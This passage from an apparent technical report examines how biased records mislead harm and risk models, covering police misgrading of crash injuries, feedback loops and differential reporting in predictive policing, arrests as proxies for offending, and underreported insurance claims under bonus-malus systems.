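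Police grading looks worse in Michigan's figures, but the measure used to check it is weaker. In *Data Quality Assessment of Pedestrian, Bicyclist, and Motorcycle Crashes in Michigan*, Bowman, Flannagan and colleagues (2023) compared police grades with the Revised Trauma Score, which ambulance crews calculate from vital signs such as blood pressure. They treated scores of 3 to 10 as equivalent to an A, and 11 or 12 as a B, C or O. By that standard, 83 per cent of As were too high. But the score measures how stable a patient is, so somebody with a broken thigh bone and normal blood pressure can score 12. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the score is not a gold standard and that there is no standard way to convert it to police grades. About three quarters of the linked records also lacked a usable pair of grades, which left 3,268 people to compare.

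### How wrong grades flatten the harm curve

Suppose that police record every crash, so that misgrading is the only error. With h(x) again as the true risk of a serious injury, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, the share of cases recorded as serious is

h_rec(x) = Se × h(x) + (1 − Sp) × (1 − h(x))

The first product is the serious injuries that officers recognise, and the second is the lesser injuries that they grade too high. Suppose sensitivity is 0.5, a little below the Wisconsin value, and specificity is 0.95, a little above it. If 40 of 100 people are seriously hurt, officers grade 20 of them as serious and wrongly add 3 of the other 60, so a true risk of 40 per cent is recorded as 23 per cent. A true risk of 10 per cent is recorded as 9.5 per cent, and a true risk of 2 per cent as 5.9 per cent, of which 4.9 percentage points are lesser injuries graded too high.

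Rearranging the equation gives a straight line:

h_rec(x) = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × h(x)

In the example, recorded risk is 5 per cent when true risk is zero, and rises by 0.45 of a percentage point for every point of true risk. The two are equal at about 9 per cent. If the true risk across the crashes in a file averages about 9 per cent, the total number of serious injuries will look right, as it roughly did in North Carolina, but the learned curve will be too high for gentle collisions and too low for violent ones.

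Wrong severity grades can lead a planner to choose the wrong trajectory. Suppose one trajectory has a 1 per cent chance of a violent collision, which carries a 40 per cent risk of serious injury, and another has a 5 per cent chance of a gentle collision, which carries a 2 per cent risk. The true chances of serious injury are 0.4 per cent and 0.1 per cent. With the recorded risks, they are calculated as 0.23 per cent and 0.30 per cent, so the planner prefers the first trajectory, although it is four times as likely to cause a serious injury.

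Misgrading flattens the slope of a logistic harm function even when sensitivity and specificity are constant, unlike underreporting at a constant ratio. In the earlier braking example, the true risk falls from 0.29 to 0.03, but the recorded risk after misgrading falls only from 0.18 to 0.06. A logistic curve through the recorded values has a slope of 0.079, less than half the true slope of 0.177.

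The flattening would be weaker if officers judged the injury partly by the wreckage. An officer who sees a crushed car may be more likely to record an A, whatever the person's condition, which would raise sensitivity and lower specificity in violent crashes. With a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.85, a true risk of 40 per cent would be recorded as 37 per cent. Testing this would require sensitivity and specificity at each level of Δv, which the Wisconsin averages do not provide.

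### Why some comparisons find over-grading and others under-grading

Part of the disagreement comes from which group researchers start with. Researchers who start with people graded A and check how many were seriously hurt can find only over-grading, while those who start with hospital patients and look up their police grades can find only under-grading. Brubacher and colleagues did both and found large errors in each direction.

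The share of serious grades that are wrong also depends on how severe the crashes are. In the worked example, 83 per cent of serious grades are wrong where the true risk of serious injury is 2 per cent, but only 13 per cent are wrong where it is 40 per cent, even though the officers are equally accurate in both situations. This is because milder crashes cause few serious injuries and many lesser ones that officers can mistakenly grade as serious.

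This complicates comparisons between police forces. *Evaluation of Law Enforcement Agency Injury Severity Assessments* (Burdett, Bill and Noyce, 2022) covered 520 Wisconsin agencies and found that 45 to 90 per cent of A grades were overestimates, depending on the agency. Among county sheriffs' offices, over-grading was more common in populous counties and less common where officers reported more crashes. The researchers suggest that heavy workloads worsen grading and experience with crashes improves it. Both are plausible, but an agency that attends mostly minor crashes would also have a high rate, even if its officers were no worse at grading than others.

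The share of A grades judged wrong also depends on the medical threshold. Farmer (2003), in *Reliability of Police-Reported Information for Determining Crash and Injury Severity*, compared police grades with the findings of federal crash investigators and reported that 49 per cent of drivers graded A had at most minor injuries. By a similar test, a MAIS of 1, 35 per cent of the Wisconsin A grades from 2009 to 2016 were wrong. If moderate injuries also count as errors, the figure for the same Wisconsin reports rises to 64 per cent.

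### What happens when grades become money

Some cost functions express harm in money, which gives different injuries a common unit. Blincoe and colleagues estimated what an injury cost society in 2019 at each level of medical severity, including treatment, lost work and a value for lost quality of life. Their estimates were $60,456 for a person with a MAIS of 1, $2.04 million for a person with a MAIS of 3, and $11.3 million for a death.

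Blincoe and colleagues also give costs for the police grades, including 199,814 dollars for a B and 919,740 dollars for an A. The figure for an A is less than half the cost of a MAIS3 injury because it is an average over everyone graded A, and they estimate that 67 per cent of those people have a MAIS below 3. Even the cost of an O, which officially means no injury, includes 8,922 dollars for lost quality of life, because some people graded O are hurt.

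These averages are designed to reproduce national totals, but they can be badly wrong for an individual. Grading a MAIS3 injury B undervalues it by a factor of about ten, and grading a MAIS1 injury A overvalues it by a factor of about fifteen. The table applies both sets of costs to the worked example. It assumes every serious injury is a MAIS3, every other injury is a MAIS1, and officers grade everyone either A or B.

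| True risk of serious injury | Recorded risk | True average cost per injured person | Average cost from police grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.9% | $100,000 | $242,000 |
| 10% | 9.5% | $259,000 | $268,000 |
| 40% | 23% | $854,000 | $365,000 |

Moving a collision from the most dangerous situation to the least dangerous saves 754,000 dollars per injured person, but the saving estimated from police grades is only 123,000 dollars, about a sixth as much. The estimate is too low because wrong grades reduce the difference in the share of serious injuries between the two situations from 38 percentage points to 17, and the averaged costs reduce the cost difference between a serious and a lesser injury from 1.98 million dollars to 0.72 million.

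American regulators avoid pricing police grades directly. In its *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), FMCSA, the agency that regulates lorries and buses, first uses NHTSA's conversion tables to turn counts of police grades into estimated counts at each MAIS level. It then values lost quality of life as a fraction of the value of a statistical life, the amount the government assigns to preventing one death. The fraction is 0.003 for a MAIS1 injury and 0.105 for a MAIS3, a 35-fold difference. FMCSA judges whether a regulation is worthwhile using average costs across many crashes, where individual errors can offset one another. But a planner needs a separate cost for each kind of collision, and Blincoe and colleagues warn that their costs for police grades may not suit particular types of crash or vehicle.

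### When the definition of a serious injury changes

Until 2017, Wisconsin police graded an injury A if it was "incapacitating", meaning that it stopped the person from walking, driving or doing other things they could do before the crash. A badly sprained ankle could qualify. The federal definition that replaced it doesn't list sprains but does list a broken arm, even if the person can walk away. The same two injuries can therefore swap grades between one year's file and the next.

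The state held more than 1,000 hours of sessions for police trainers to prepare for the change. Burdett and colleagues found that 26 per cent of As in 2017 had only minor injuries, down from an average of 35 per cent. The share with moderate injuries rose from 29 to 36 per cent, so the overall rate of overestimates barely changed. In 2022, using data up to 2019, they found that the change had no significant effect on that rate, either immediately or over time.

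Officers missed fewer serious injuries in 2017. Based on the counts, sensitivity rose from 59 to 69 per cent, while specificity stayed at 91 per cent. If the true risk were 40 per cent, this change would raise the recorded risk from about 29 to 33 per cent, even though injuries were no more severe. The exact size of the shift is uncertain because the 2017 figures cover only one year and Wisconsin had also changed its linkage method in 2013.

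When a regression pools years and states, a change in the definition of a severity grade can look like a change in harm. The CRSS file used for the Munich harm function starts in 2016, and states adopted the federal definition at different times up to 2019. If the new definition produces more A grades for the same injuries, any feature that became more common over those years, such as a newer type of car, can appear to make crashes more harmful. Definitions also vary outside the United States, as *How accurate is the identification of serious traffic injuries by Police?* (2013) notes in a comparison of Australian police and hospital data.

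Medical definitions also change. NHTSA's crash databases have used several editions of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, and Blincoe and colleagues discarded conversion tables based on older ones. Burdett and colleagues (2022) propose replacing MAIS3+ with an Injury Severity Score of 9 in future comparisons. This score adds up the squares of the AIS scores for the three worst-injured parts of the body. One serious injury gives 3², or 9, but so do two moderate injuries and a minor one (4 + 4 + 1). The new threshold would therefore count as correct some A grades that MAIS3+ counts as overestimates.

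### Errors that differ between groups

Grading errors flatten the harm curve when they are the same for everyone, and when they differ between groups they also change how the groups compare. The distributions that Blincoe and colleagues use to convert grades show how much the injury severity a grade represents depends on who receives it. The table gives the chance that a person with each grade has a MAIS of 3 or more, or dies.

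| Police grade | Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Vehicle occupants, passenger vehicle towed | Belted occupants, no passenger vehicle towed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36% | 31% | 10% |
| B | 6.4% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| C | 3.6% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| O | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 0% |

At every grade, motorcyclists and people outside cars are the most likely to be seriously hurt. A harm function that treats a grade of A as the same injury for everyone will therefore underestimate the harm to them relative to people in cars, especially belted occupants in minor crashes. The figures for these two groups come from crashes in 1982 to 1986, because NHTSA's newer investigations don't include them. Blincoe and colleagues kept the old figures, reasoning that these groups are still as vulnerable as they were then.

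Michigan's data suggest that police treat cyclists differently from other vulnerable road users. Among people whom police did not record as killed, 36 per cent of motorcyclists and 24 per cent of cyclists received an A from police. By the ambulance scores, 8 per cent of motorcyclists and 30 per cent of cyclists were at the equivalent of an A or worse. If the ambulance scores are right, a harm function fitted to police grades would wrongly rank motorcyclists' injuries above cyclists'. But those scores imply that cyclists were nearly four times as likely as motorcyclists to be in a serious condition, which is hard to believe. Ambulance crews may have been more likely to record a full score for badly hurt cyclists, which would exaggerate the difference.

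Farmer found that among drivers graded A, 53 per cent of women had at most minor injuries, compared with 44 per cent of men. The figure was 50 per cent for younger drivers and 37 per cent for elderly ones. Officers may judge these groups differently, but the gaps could also appear if officers grade everyone with equal accuracy. A group with more serious injuries, as older people tend to have, will then have a smaller share of overestimates among its As. The share of wrong As cannot distinguish these explanations, so researchers would need each group's sensitivity and specificity.

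There is less evidence on ethnicity. Bowman and colleagues compared the race that Michigan police recorded with the race that ambulance crews recorded, but they did not break down severity errors by race. The police began recording race only in 2021. The two sources agreed for 88 per cent of motorcyclists, 82 per cent of cyclists and 77 per cent of pedestrians, and the mismatches did not favour any particular group. A researcher testing whether officers grade some ethnic groups' injuries less accurately would first have to decide which source to believe for nearly a quarter of the pedestrians.

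## Police records and the feedback from where police look

Police officers go looking for crime and record more of it where they look, which introduces a source of error that crash records mostly lack. The reporting probability r(x) therefore depends on where officers patrolled. If a learning system also chooses where to send patrols, its predictions affect which events it learns from next.

### Reported crime and discovered crime

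Police records contain reported crimes, which a victim or witness tells the police about, and discovered crimes, which an officer sees happen or finds evidence of, for example by searching somebody's pockets. Burglary victims often call the police, but the two parties to a drug sale almost never do.

*The accuracy of crime statistics* (Buil-Gil, Moretti and Langton, 2022) reports figures from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks people about crimes against them, including those the police don't know about. In 2011/12 the police had witnessed 2.3 per cent of the crimes they knew about and discovered another 2.2 per cent in some other way. The survey omits drug offences and other crimes without a direct victim, where discovery by the police matters far more.

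Police forces use these records to predict where crime will happen. Courts and parole boards use risk assessment tools to predict who will offend again, and developers usually train those tools on later arrests. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police among deployed British systems. It warns that arrest is a poor proxy for offending, particularly for offences officers discover through stop and search.

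The best-known place-based system is PredPol, an American product that borrows a model of earthquake aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the expected crime rate in an area at time t:

rate(t) = μ + Σ θ ω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate and the tᵢ are the times of past incidents there. Each incident adds a boost that fades at rate ω, and θ is the number of further incidents each incident is expected to trigger. The formula does not distinguish between kinds of incident. If the file includes crimes that police discovered themselves, an offence that an officer found because the software sent a patrol to the area raises the forecast as much as one reported by a resident.

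### The loop as an urn

A system trained on police records predicts the most crime where the records show the most incidents, and the police send patrols there. Officers find some of the crime where they patrol but none elsewhere. They add what they find to the records, and the system trains on the enlarged records before making its next prediction.

Ensign and colleagues reduced this to one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded incident in area A or area B. Every day the officer draws a ball, visits that area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. Suppose that a visit to either area has the same chance of finding a crime, and that the urn starts with one ball for each. The first few days might go like this:

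| Day | Balls, A to B | Chance of a visit to A | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | Officer visits A and finds a crime |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% | Officer visits A and finds a crime |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% | Officer visits B and finds nothing |
| 4 | 3 to 1 | 75% | Officer visits A and finds a crime |
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 80% | |

Nothing in the process pulls the chance back towards 50 per cent. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls, and c_A and c_B the chances that a visit finds a crime, the next ball added is an A ball with probability

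n_A c_A / (n_A c_A + n_B c_B)

When c_A and c_B are equal, they cancel, leaving A's current share of the urn. New records therefore repeat, on average, the share in the old ones. If the urn starts with one ball for each area, the long-run share of visits to A is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100 per cent. If it starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, perhaps because police used to patrol A more heavily, A's share will probably end within about five points of 60 per cent. An officer who instead chose areas by tossing a fair coin would soon learn that the two areas have the same amount of crime.

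If crime rates differ even slightly, the share of patrols that the urn sends to the area with more crime approaches 100 per cent. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10 and 11 per cent. But the urn can approach this limit extremely slowly. With those rates and equal starting records, an urn that followed its average path would send 90 per cent of patrols to the higher-crime area only after that area's record had grown about 30-billion-fold.

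Deleting old records makes the runaway feedback much faster, because each new record then counts for more. PredPol trains on a limited window of recent records. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with estimated drug incidents for two parts of Oakland, California, and removed each ball with a probability of 1 per cent per round. The busier area had 56.7 per cent of the incidents, but its share of patrols moved towards 100 per cent over 1,000 days.

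Reported crimes weaken the feedback loop because residents call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered incidents equal weight, their urn model still settled on the wrong share, but their formula puts it at about 60 per cent, only three points too high. This result depends on the assumption that residents of both areas report the same proportion of crimes.

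### Discarding records in proportion to patrols

To correct this feedback, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discovered incidents before the system trains on them. If the officer goes to A on 60 per cent of days, the system discards 60 per cent of the incidents found in A and 40 per cent of those found in B. With equal crime, A then gains balls at a rate of 0.6 × 0.4 × c and B at 0.4 × 0.6 × c. These rates are equal, so the urn's contents can come to reflect that the areas are alike. The filter does not apply to reported incidents because they do not depend on patrols.

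The filter randomly keeps or drops incidents so that, on average, each counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, as NHTSA's weights do for oversampled pedestrian crashes. This works because the system sets the chance of a patrol, which means that part of r(x) is known. In simulations of PredPol with Oakland data, the forecasts varied wildly between runs without the filter but fluctuated around the correct share with it.

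A police force would need to know how each incident came to be recorded before it could apply the filter. Ensign and colleagues also warn that the method may fail if discovered and reported incidents do not track true crime rates. An officer who searches more people per hour in A than in B would find more crime in A on every visit, and discarding records based on how often each area is patrolled would not remove the difference.

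### Drug arrests in Oakland

The technical debate began with an earlier simulation in Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). To measure drug crime without police data, Lum and Isaac built a synthetic population that matched Oakland's residents and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each part of the city used illegal drugs. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but police records for 2010 contained about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

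Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. This run included no feedback, so the disparity came from the existing records. To test feedback, they increased the crimes observed in targeted squares by 20 per cent and added the extra incidents to the algorithm's data. The gap between predicted crime in targeted and untargeted squares widened over the year.

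The 20 per cent figure was an assumption, and where drug users live is an imperfect guide to where drug offences happen. HRDAG, the research group behind the paper, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 per cent of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than selling to take place near home. It adds that the feedback result does not depend on the estimates of drug use. PredPol's stronger objection was that it does not use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests in its forecasts.

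The Oakland simulation also contained no forecasts that PredPol had issued. The Markup (2021) later obtained some and noted that few independent reviews existed because vendors had not released their raw data. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries* summarises The Markup's finding that predictions were often orders of magnitude more frequent in neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. Prediction counts alone cannot show how much of that gap was error.

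### What later simulations and field trials found

Newer work suggests that the feedback loop exists, but that its direction depends on the city and the type of crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare PredPol with conventional hot-spot maps, which smooth past incidents into a density and send officers to the peaks. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting each crime, two had a 75 per cent chance, and so on. The simulation fed detected crimes back into the data. In four of the eight scenarios, it also added a random 40 per cent of all crimes to represent reports.

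PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight scenarios, and in five it had the smallest gap in average police share between Black and White neighbourhoods. But its distribution of officers across neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight. The distribution also became more unequal in six scenarios with hot-spot maps based on a month of data, and in three with maps based on a longer history. PredPol shifted officers towards Black neighbourhoods over time when Semsar and colleagues used only aggravated assaults, but towards White ones in most scenarios when they used all crimes.

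The Baltimore results isolate the effect of feedback and show little about the bias already in the police records. Semsar and colleagues treated the recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened and applied the same 40 per cent reporting rate everywhere. They also assumed that patrols do not deter crime.

Field trials give more mixed results. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler) reported a randomised trial in which human analysts chose the hot spots on some days and an algorithm chose them on others. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests were more common in the places the algorithm chose, but not after adjustment for the crime rate. These findings are only partly reassuring, because the researchers had ties to PredPol, the adjustment relied on recorded crime, and the analysts used for comparison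 may have drawn on the same files. Semsar and colleagues also point out that the trial did not examine the effects of long-term use.

In a Pittsburgh trial, officers made only four arrests during 20,000 hot-spot patrols, while serious violent crime fell by 34 per cent in temporary hot spots and 24 per cent in chronic ones. Patrols like these add almost nothing to police records, so the runaway feedback loop would hardly operate. Deterrence could even reverse it, because recorded crime would fall where patrols succeed and the next forecast would send officers elsewhere. Other trials found less deterrence. A randomised evaluation in Shreveport, Louisiana, for example, found no meaningful drop in property crime, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds that feedback in general can perpetuate, reinforce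 or reduce bias.

### Bogotá: bias without any patrols

PredPol's defence implies that a forecast based on victims' reports would avoid the problem. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested this with figures from Bogotá. The city's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents twice a year and asks whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share who had been victims ranged from 5 to 18 per cent across the 19 urban districts, and the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13 to 33 per cent.

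These differences in reporting are large enough to reverse a comparison between districts. In Usaquén, 18 per cent of residents were victims and 13 per cent of those reported it, so about 2.3 per cent of residents had a crime on file. In Kennedy, 13 per cent were victims and 28 per cent of those reported it, which gives about 3.6 per cent. Kennedy's crime rate would therefore look over 50 per cent higher in police data, even though Usaquén had more victims per resident.

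Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime across the city. They generated incidents with an aftershock model similar to PredPol's, then thinned them to match each district's victimisation rate, which gave the true crimes. They thinned these again by each district's reporting rate to get the crimes reported to police. They discarded the first 500 days and used the next 1,500 to fit one forecasting model to the true crimes and another to the reported crimes. For each of the following 189 days, each model ranked the city's one-kilometre squares and labelled the top 50, about 5.7 per cent of the city's area, as hot spots. They repeated the whole process 50 times with new simulated crimes.

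The model trained on all crimes predicted about the right number of hot spots in every district, but the model trained on reported crimes predicted only 20 per cent of the correct number in Usaquén and 126 per cent in Kennedy, an average of 3.3 squares too many. A square in Kennedy could become a hot spot with 0.27 expected true crimes a day, while one in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 per cent of victims reported, needed 0.73. These rates are low because the simulation scaled the population down by a factor of 40. A simple moving average of past counts produced similar errors.

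This simulation includes no police officers. The two models had the same form and the same underlying crimes, so the difference between them must come from the missing reports. Removing arrests from the data therefore stops the feedback between patrols and records but leaves the variation in r(x) between districts.

Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate corrects only part of the distortion. When Akpinar and colleagues tried it, most districts got about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. Usaquén's reporting rate is 13 per cent, so the correction multiplies the forecast for every square there by 7.7. A square that happens to have two reports gets a forecast based on about 15 crimes, while one where no victim reported gets a forecast near zero. Correcting this would require a reporting rate for every square, which a survey of 10,000 people is too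 small to provide. The survey also recorded where victims lived, not where the crimes took place.

The misallocation did not follow wealth. Usaquén is one of the richest districts in Bogotá, and the districts with too few predicted hot spots included both rich and poor ones. Akpinar and colleagues expect the pattern to differ in places where reporting is more closely tied to socioeconomic conditions.

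### Why small areas come out worse

Forecasts usually cover small areas because patrols can visit only a few streets at a time. Buil-Gil and colleagues examined how using small areas affects accuracy. They created a synthetic population of 503,127 people to match Manchester's 2011 census, then used the national crime survey to simulate the crimes against them and which of those crimes the police learned about. They kept the 452,604 crimes that took place near victims' homes and compared all of these with the ones known to police at four geographic scales.

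Police missed about 62 per cent of crimes on average, whether the areas compared were small or large, but the figure varied much more between small areas. It ranged from 49 to 74 per cent across 1,530 census output areas, each with around 125 households, but only from 61 to 64 per cent across 32 wards. The range was wider for thefts of personal property, with police knowing about all of them in one output area and none in another.

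Buil-Gil and colleagues attribute this to neighbours' tendency to resemble one another. People reluctant to call the police are concentrated in particular streets, while a ward mixes them with others. Their figures suggest that chance matters more. If every crime in Manchester had the same 62 per cent probability of staying unknown to the police, small areas would still vary more than wards because they contain fewer crimes. The last column of the table gives the spread that chance alone would produce in an area with the average number of crimes.

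| Type of area | Average simulated crimes per area | Spread in share unknown (standard deviation) | Spread from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output area | 296 | 3.3 points | 2.8 points |
| Lower layer area | 1,605 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Middle layer area | 7,940 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Ward | 14,144 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A developer can reduce chance variation by using more years of data, but this does not reduce a lasting difference in willingness to call the police. The simulation probably understates such differences because it predicted reporting from a handful of characteristics, such as age, sex and deprivation, and did not include trust in the police.

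### Are serious crimes recorded well enough?

Police records miss many serious violent crimes. Akpinar and colleagues cite the 2018 American victim survey, in which victims said that police learned of 63 per cent of robberies, 61 per cent of aggravated assaults and only 25 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults. Defenders of police data often argue that the gaps mostly concern minor offences, since serious crimes have victims who want help and officers have less discretion about whether to act. This argument has some force for crashes, because police files contain nearly all deaths, but it is much weaker for violent crime.

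Tools that predict reoffending miss more cases because they usually count arrests. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined violent crimes that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Multiplying the arrest rates for these crimes by the survey's reporting rates gives a rough estimate of the share of offences that lead to an arrest, the proxy label.

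| Offence | Reported to police | Recorded offences that led to an arrest | Arrests per 100 offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggravated assault | 61% | 50% | 31 |
| Simple assault | 38% | 50% | 19 |
| Robbery | 63% | 24% | 15 |
| Rape | 25% | 24% | 6 |

These figures are approximate because the two sources cover different years and places and define rape differently. But they imply that an aggravated assault is five times as likely as a rape to appear in the arrest data used to train a tool. Fogliato and colleagues warn that tools trained on such data could underestimate the risk from sex offenders and encourage unwarranted leniency.

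For their main analysis, Fogliato and colleagues kept about 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. Police made an arrest in 36 per cent of robberries with White offenders and 19 per cent of those with Black offenders. For aggravated assault, the rates were 62 and 44 per cent. The gap was small for rape and murder. The higher arrest rates for White offenders are the opposite of what the Oakland drug arrests would suggest.

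Much of the difference came from where people lived. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 per cent in and around Nashville. Within each city, arrest rates for Black and White offenders were similar, but Memphis accounted for 51 per cent of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and 5 per cent of those with White offenders. Suppose two people, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 40 per cent chance of committing one assault after release. The chance that they commit an assault and are arrested for it is about 10 per cent in Memphis and 22 per cent in Nashville, so a tool trained on arrests would rate the person in Nashville as about twice as dangerous.

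Low arrest rates could reflect less police effort for Black victims or less cooperation from residents who distrust the police, and the data cannot separate the two. The data also don't support a single correction for race, because the association between race and arrest changed in size and sometimes in sign when Fogliato and colleagues fitted a regression to different subsets of incidents. A developer who adjusted a tool until it predicted arrests equally well for both racial groups could make its predictions of offending less fair.

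The same difficulty affects audits. Liberty Investigates' *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* describes more than 36,000 performance scores for the prediction models of Avon and Somerset Police, in England. An independent analyst judged that some showed "genuinely poor predictive performance". If those scores compare predictions with later police records, as is usual, even an excellent score would not show how well the models predict crime itself.

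Speeding can be measured independently of police records, which avoids this problem. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used phone location data to measure the speed of 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida, then matched the drivers to police citations. At the same speed, drivers from ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 per cent more likely than white drivers to receive a citation, and they paid 23 to 34 per cent more in fines. Differences in accidents or repeat offending did not explain the gap. A model that treated citations as the label for dangerous driving would therefore overestimate the danger from minority drivers, relative to white drivers, by roughly a quarter to a third, even if every citation was deserved.

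## Insurance claims as a measure of harm

Insurance claims depend much less than police records on where officers patrol, because the person who suffered the loss usually files the claim. But a loss leads to a paid claim only if somebody is entitled to compensation and asks for it, and the insurer agrees to pay. A cyclist who slips on ice may have nobody to claim from, a driver with a dented door may prefer to pay for the repair, and an insurer may reject a claim for a genuine injury for lack of evidence.

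### When a policyholder claims

Suppose that repairing a driver's car would cost L. The policy has a deductible D, the part of any loss that the driver must bear, so a claim brings in L − D. It also raises the premium by ΔP_k in the k-th year afterwards. If β is what a dollar due in a year is worth today, the driver gains from claiming only when

L > D + Σ βᵏ ΔP_k

With a $500 deductible and an extra $300 a year in premiums for three years, a driver gains from claiming only if the loss exceeds $1,400, before discounting. A driver with a $1,300 loss would receive $800 and then pay $900 in higher premiums. Discounting the extra premiums at 5 per cent a year lowers the threshold to about $1,317.

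This makes claims rarer than losses and larger on average, a bias like the one that arises when crashes are missing from police files. The table is based on the assumptions that losses follow an exponential distribution and that every driver uses the $1,400 threshold.

| Type of collision | True average loss | Share claimed | Average claimed loss | Claimed loss per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
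| Slow | $1,000 | 25% | $2,400 | $592 |
| Fast | $5,000 | 76% | $6,400 | $4,837 |

A fast collision costs five times as much as a slow one. A developer who compares average claims will get a ratio of 2.7 and underestimate the benefit of slowing down. If the developer instead divides the total claimed by the known number of collisions at each speed, the ratio will be 8.2 and they will overestimate the benefit.

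### Bonus hunger

European motor insurers commonly use a bonus-malus system, in which a year without claims moves a driver into a cheaper premium class and a claim moves them into a more expensive one. The size of the claim often makes no difference. Actuaries call the resulting reluctance to claim "hunger for bonus". It also affects claims for damage to other people, because a driver at fault can pay the victim directly so that the insurer doesn't find out.

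Lemaire's *La soif du bonus* (1977) worked out the best thresholds for a driver under such a system. The cost of claiming today also depends on accidents the driver may have later, so adding up the premium increases is not enough. Lemaire began with a driver who claims for everything, calculated the expected future costs in each class, and used them to find the losses not worth claiming. Repeating the calculation with the new thresholds eventually gives the best ones.

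Lemaire applied this to Belgium's system of 18 classes, with premiums from 60 to 200 per cent of a base rate of 10,000 francs. In the cheapest class, drivers do best to pay for losses of up to 2,511 francs themselves, which leaves 35 per cent of accidents unreported. The threshold reaches 26,238 francs for drivers in an expensive class who have gone two years without a claim, because two more claim-free years would move them straight to a much cheaper class. These drivers would leave 90 per cent of their accidents unreported. The probability that the same damage is reported can therefore vary widely with the driver's insurance history.

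If every driver followed the best claiming strategy, 41 per cent of accidents would eventually go unreported, and annual claims per driver would fall from 0.21 to 0.124. Actual drivers are probably less calculating. Lemaire cites a Swiss study that found a fall in claims of up to 30 per cent.

Most of the hidden accidents are cheap. In Lemaire's data on 225,330 Belgian accidents from 1970, leaving out those below the 2,511-franc threshold removes about a third of accidents but only about 2 per cent of their total cost. The average claim rises from 17,337 francs to about 25,900. This matters little to an insurer because the total barely changes, but a developer who used the average claim to measure the harm of a collision would overestimate it by almost 50 per cent. Lemaire had to use figures from 1970 because Belgium made the system compulsory in 1971 and bonus hunger visibly distorted the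 later data.

In *The True Claim Amount and Frequency Distributions within a Bonus-Malus System*, Walhin and Paris (2000) tried to recover the true size and frequency of losses from distorted claims data. They assumed that true losses follow an exponential distribution and that some drivers report every loss while the rest use Lemaire's thresholds to decide which losses to report. They then adjusted the loss distribution, the accident rates and the thresholds in turn until all three were consistent. Their example combines claim counts for about 120,000 policyholders with a small set of invented claim amounts.

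| Per policyholder per year | In the claims file | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accidents | 0.155 | 0.212 |
| Average loss | 113.40 | 85.32 |
| Total loss | 17.58 | 18.11 |

The correction raises frequency by 37 per cent and lowers average severity by 25 per cent, but raises the total by only 3 per cent. The estimated accident rate rises by 17 per cent for the safest group of drivers, 47 per cent for the middle group and 16 per cent for the riskiest, whose members are often already near the maximum premium and have little to lose by claiming. Uncorrected claims would therefore understate the difference between the middle group and the safest one. Because the amounts are invented, these figures illustrate the method and do not measure real underreporting. Walhin and Paris also show that the estimated share of drivers who report everything, 41 per cent, depends on the assumed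 shape of the loss distribution.

Recent models of the decision to report a loss are more detailed but still have a threshold. *Optimal Underreporting and Competitive Equilibrium* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers drivers who can switch between two competing insurers. In this model, the best threshold is the same at both because drivers keep their premium class when they switch. *To report or not to report* (Enzi and Thonhauser, 2026) includes a deductible and a waiting period before a driver can return to the lower premium. Each new claim restarts the wait, so the best threshold can change from month to month.

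The same incentive reduces reports to the police. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, many drivers don't report crashes because they want to avoid a premium increase. A developer who combines police and insurance records may therefore still miss crashes that are absent from both.

### Why payment differs from harm

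Once somebody claims, the payment depends on the law and the claimant's finances as well as the injury. California reduces compensation in proportion to fault, so a person with losses of $100,000 who was 20 per cent to blame for a crash could recover $80,000. In Maryland the same person would generally get nothing, because their own negligence contributed to the accident. Policy limits also cap what the insurer pays. If the driver at fault has cover of $30,000 per person, an injury that costs $30,000 and one that costs $200,000 can produce the same payment.

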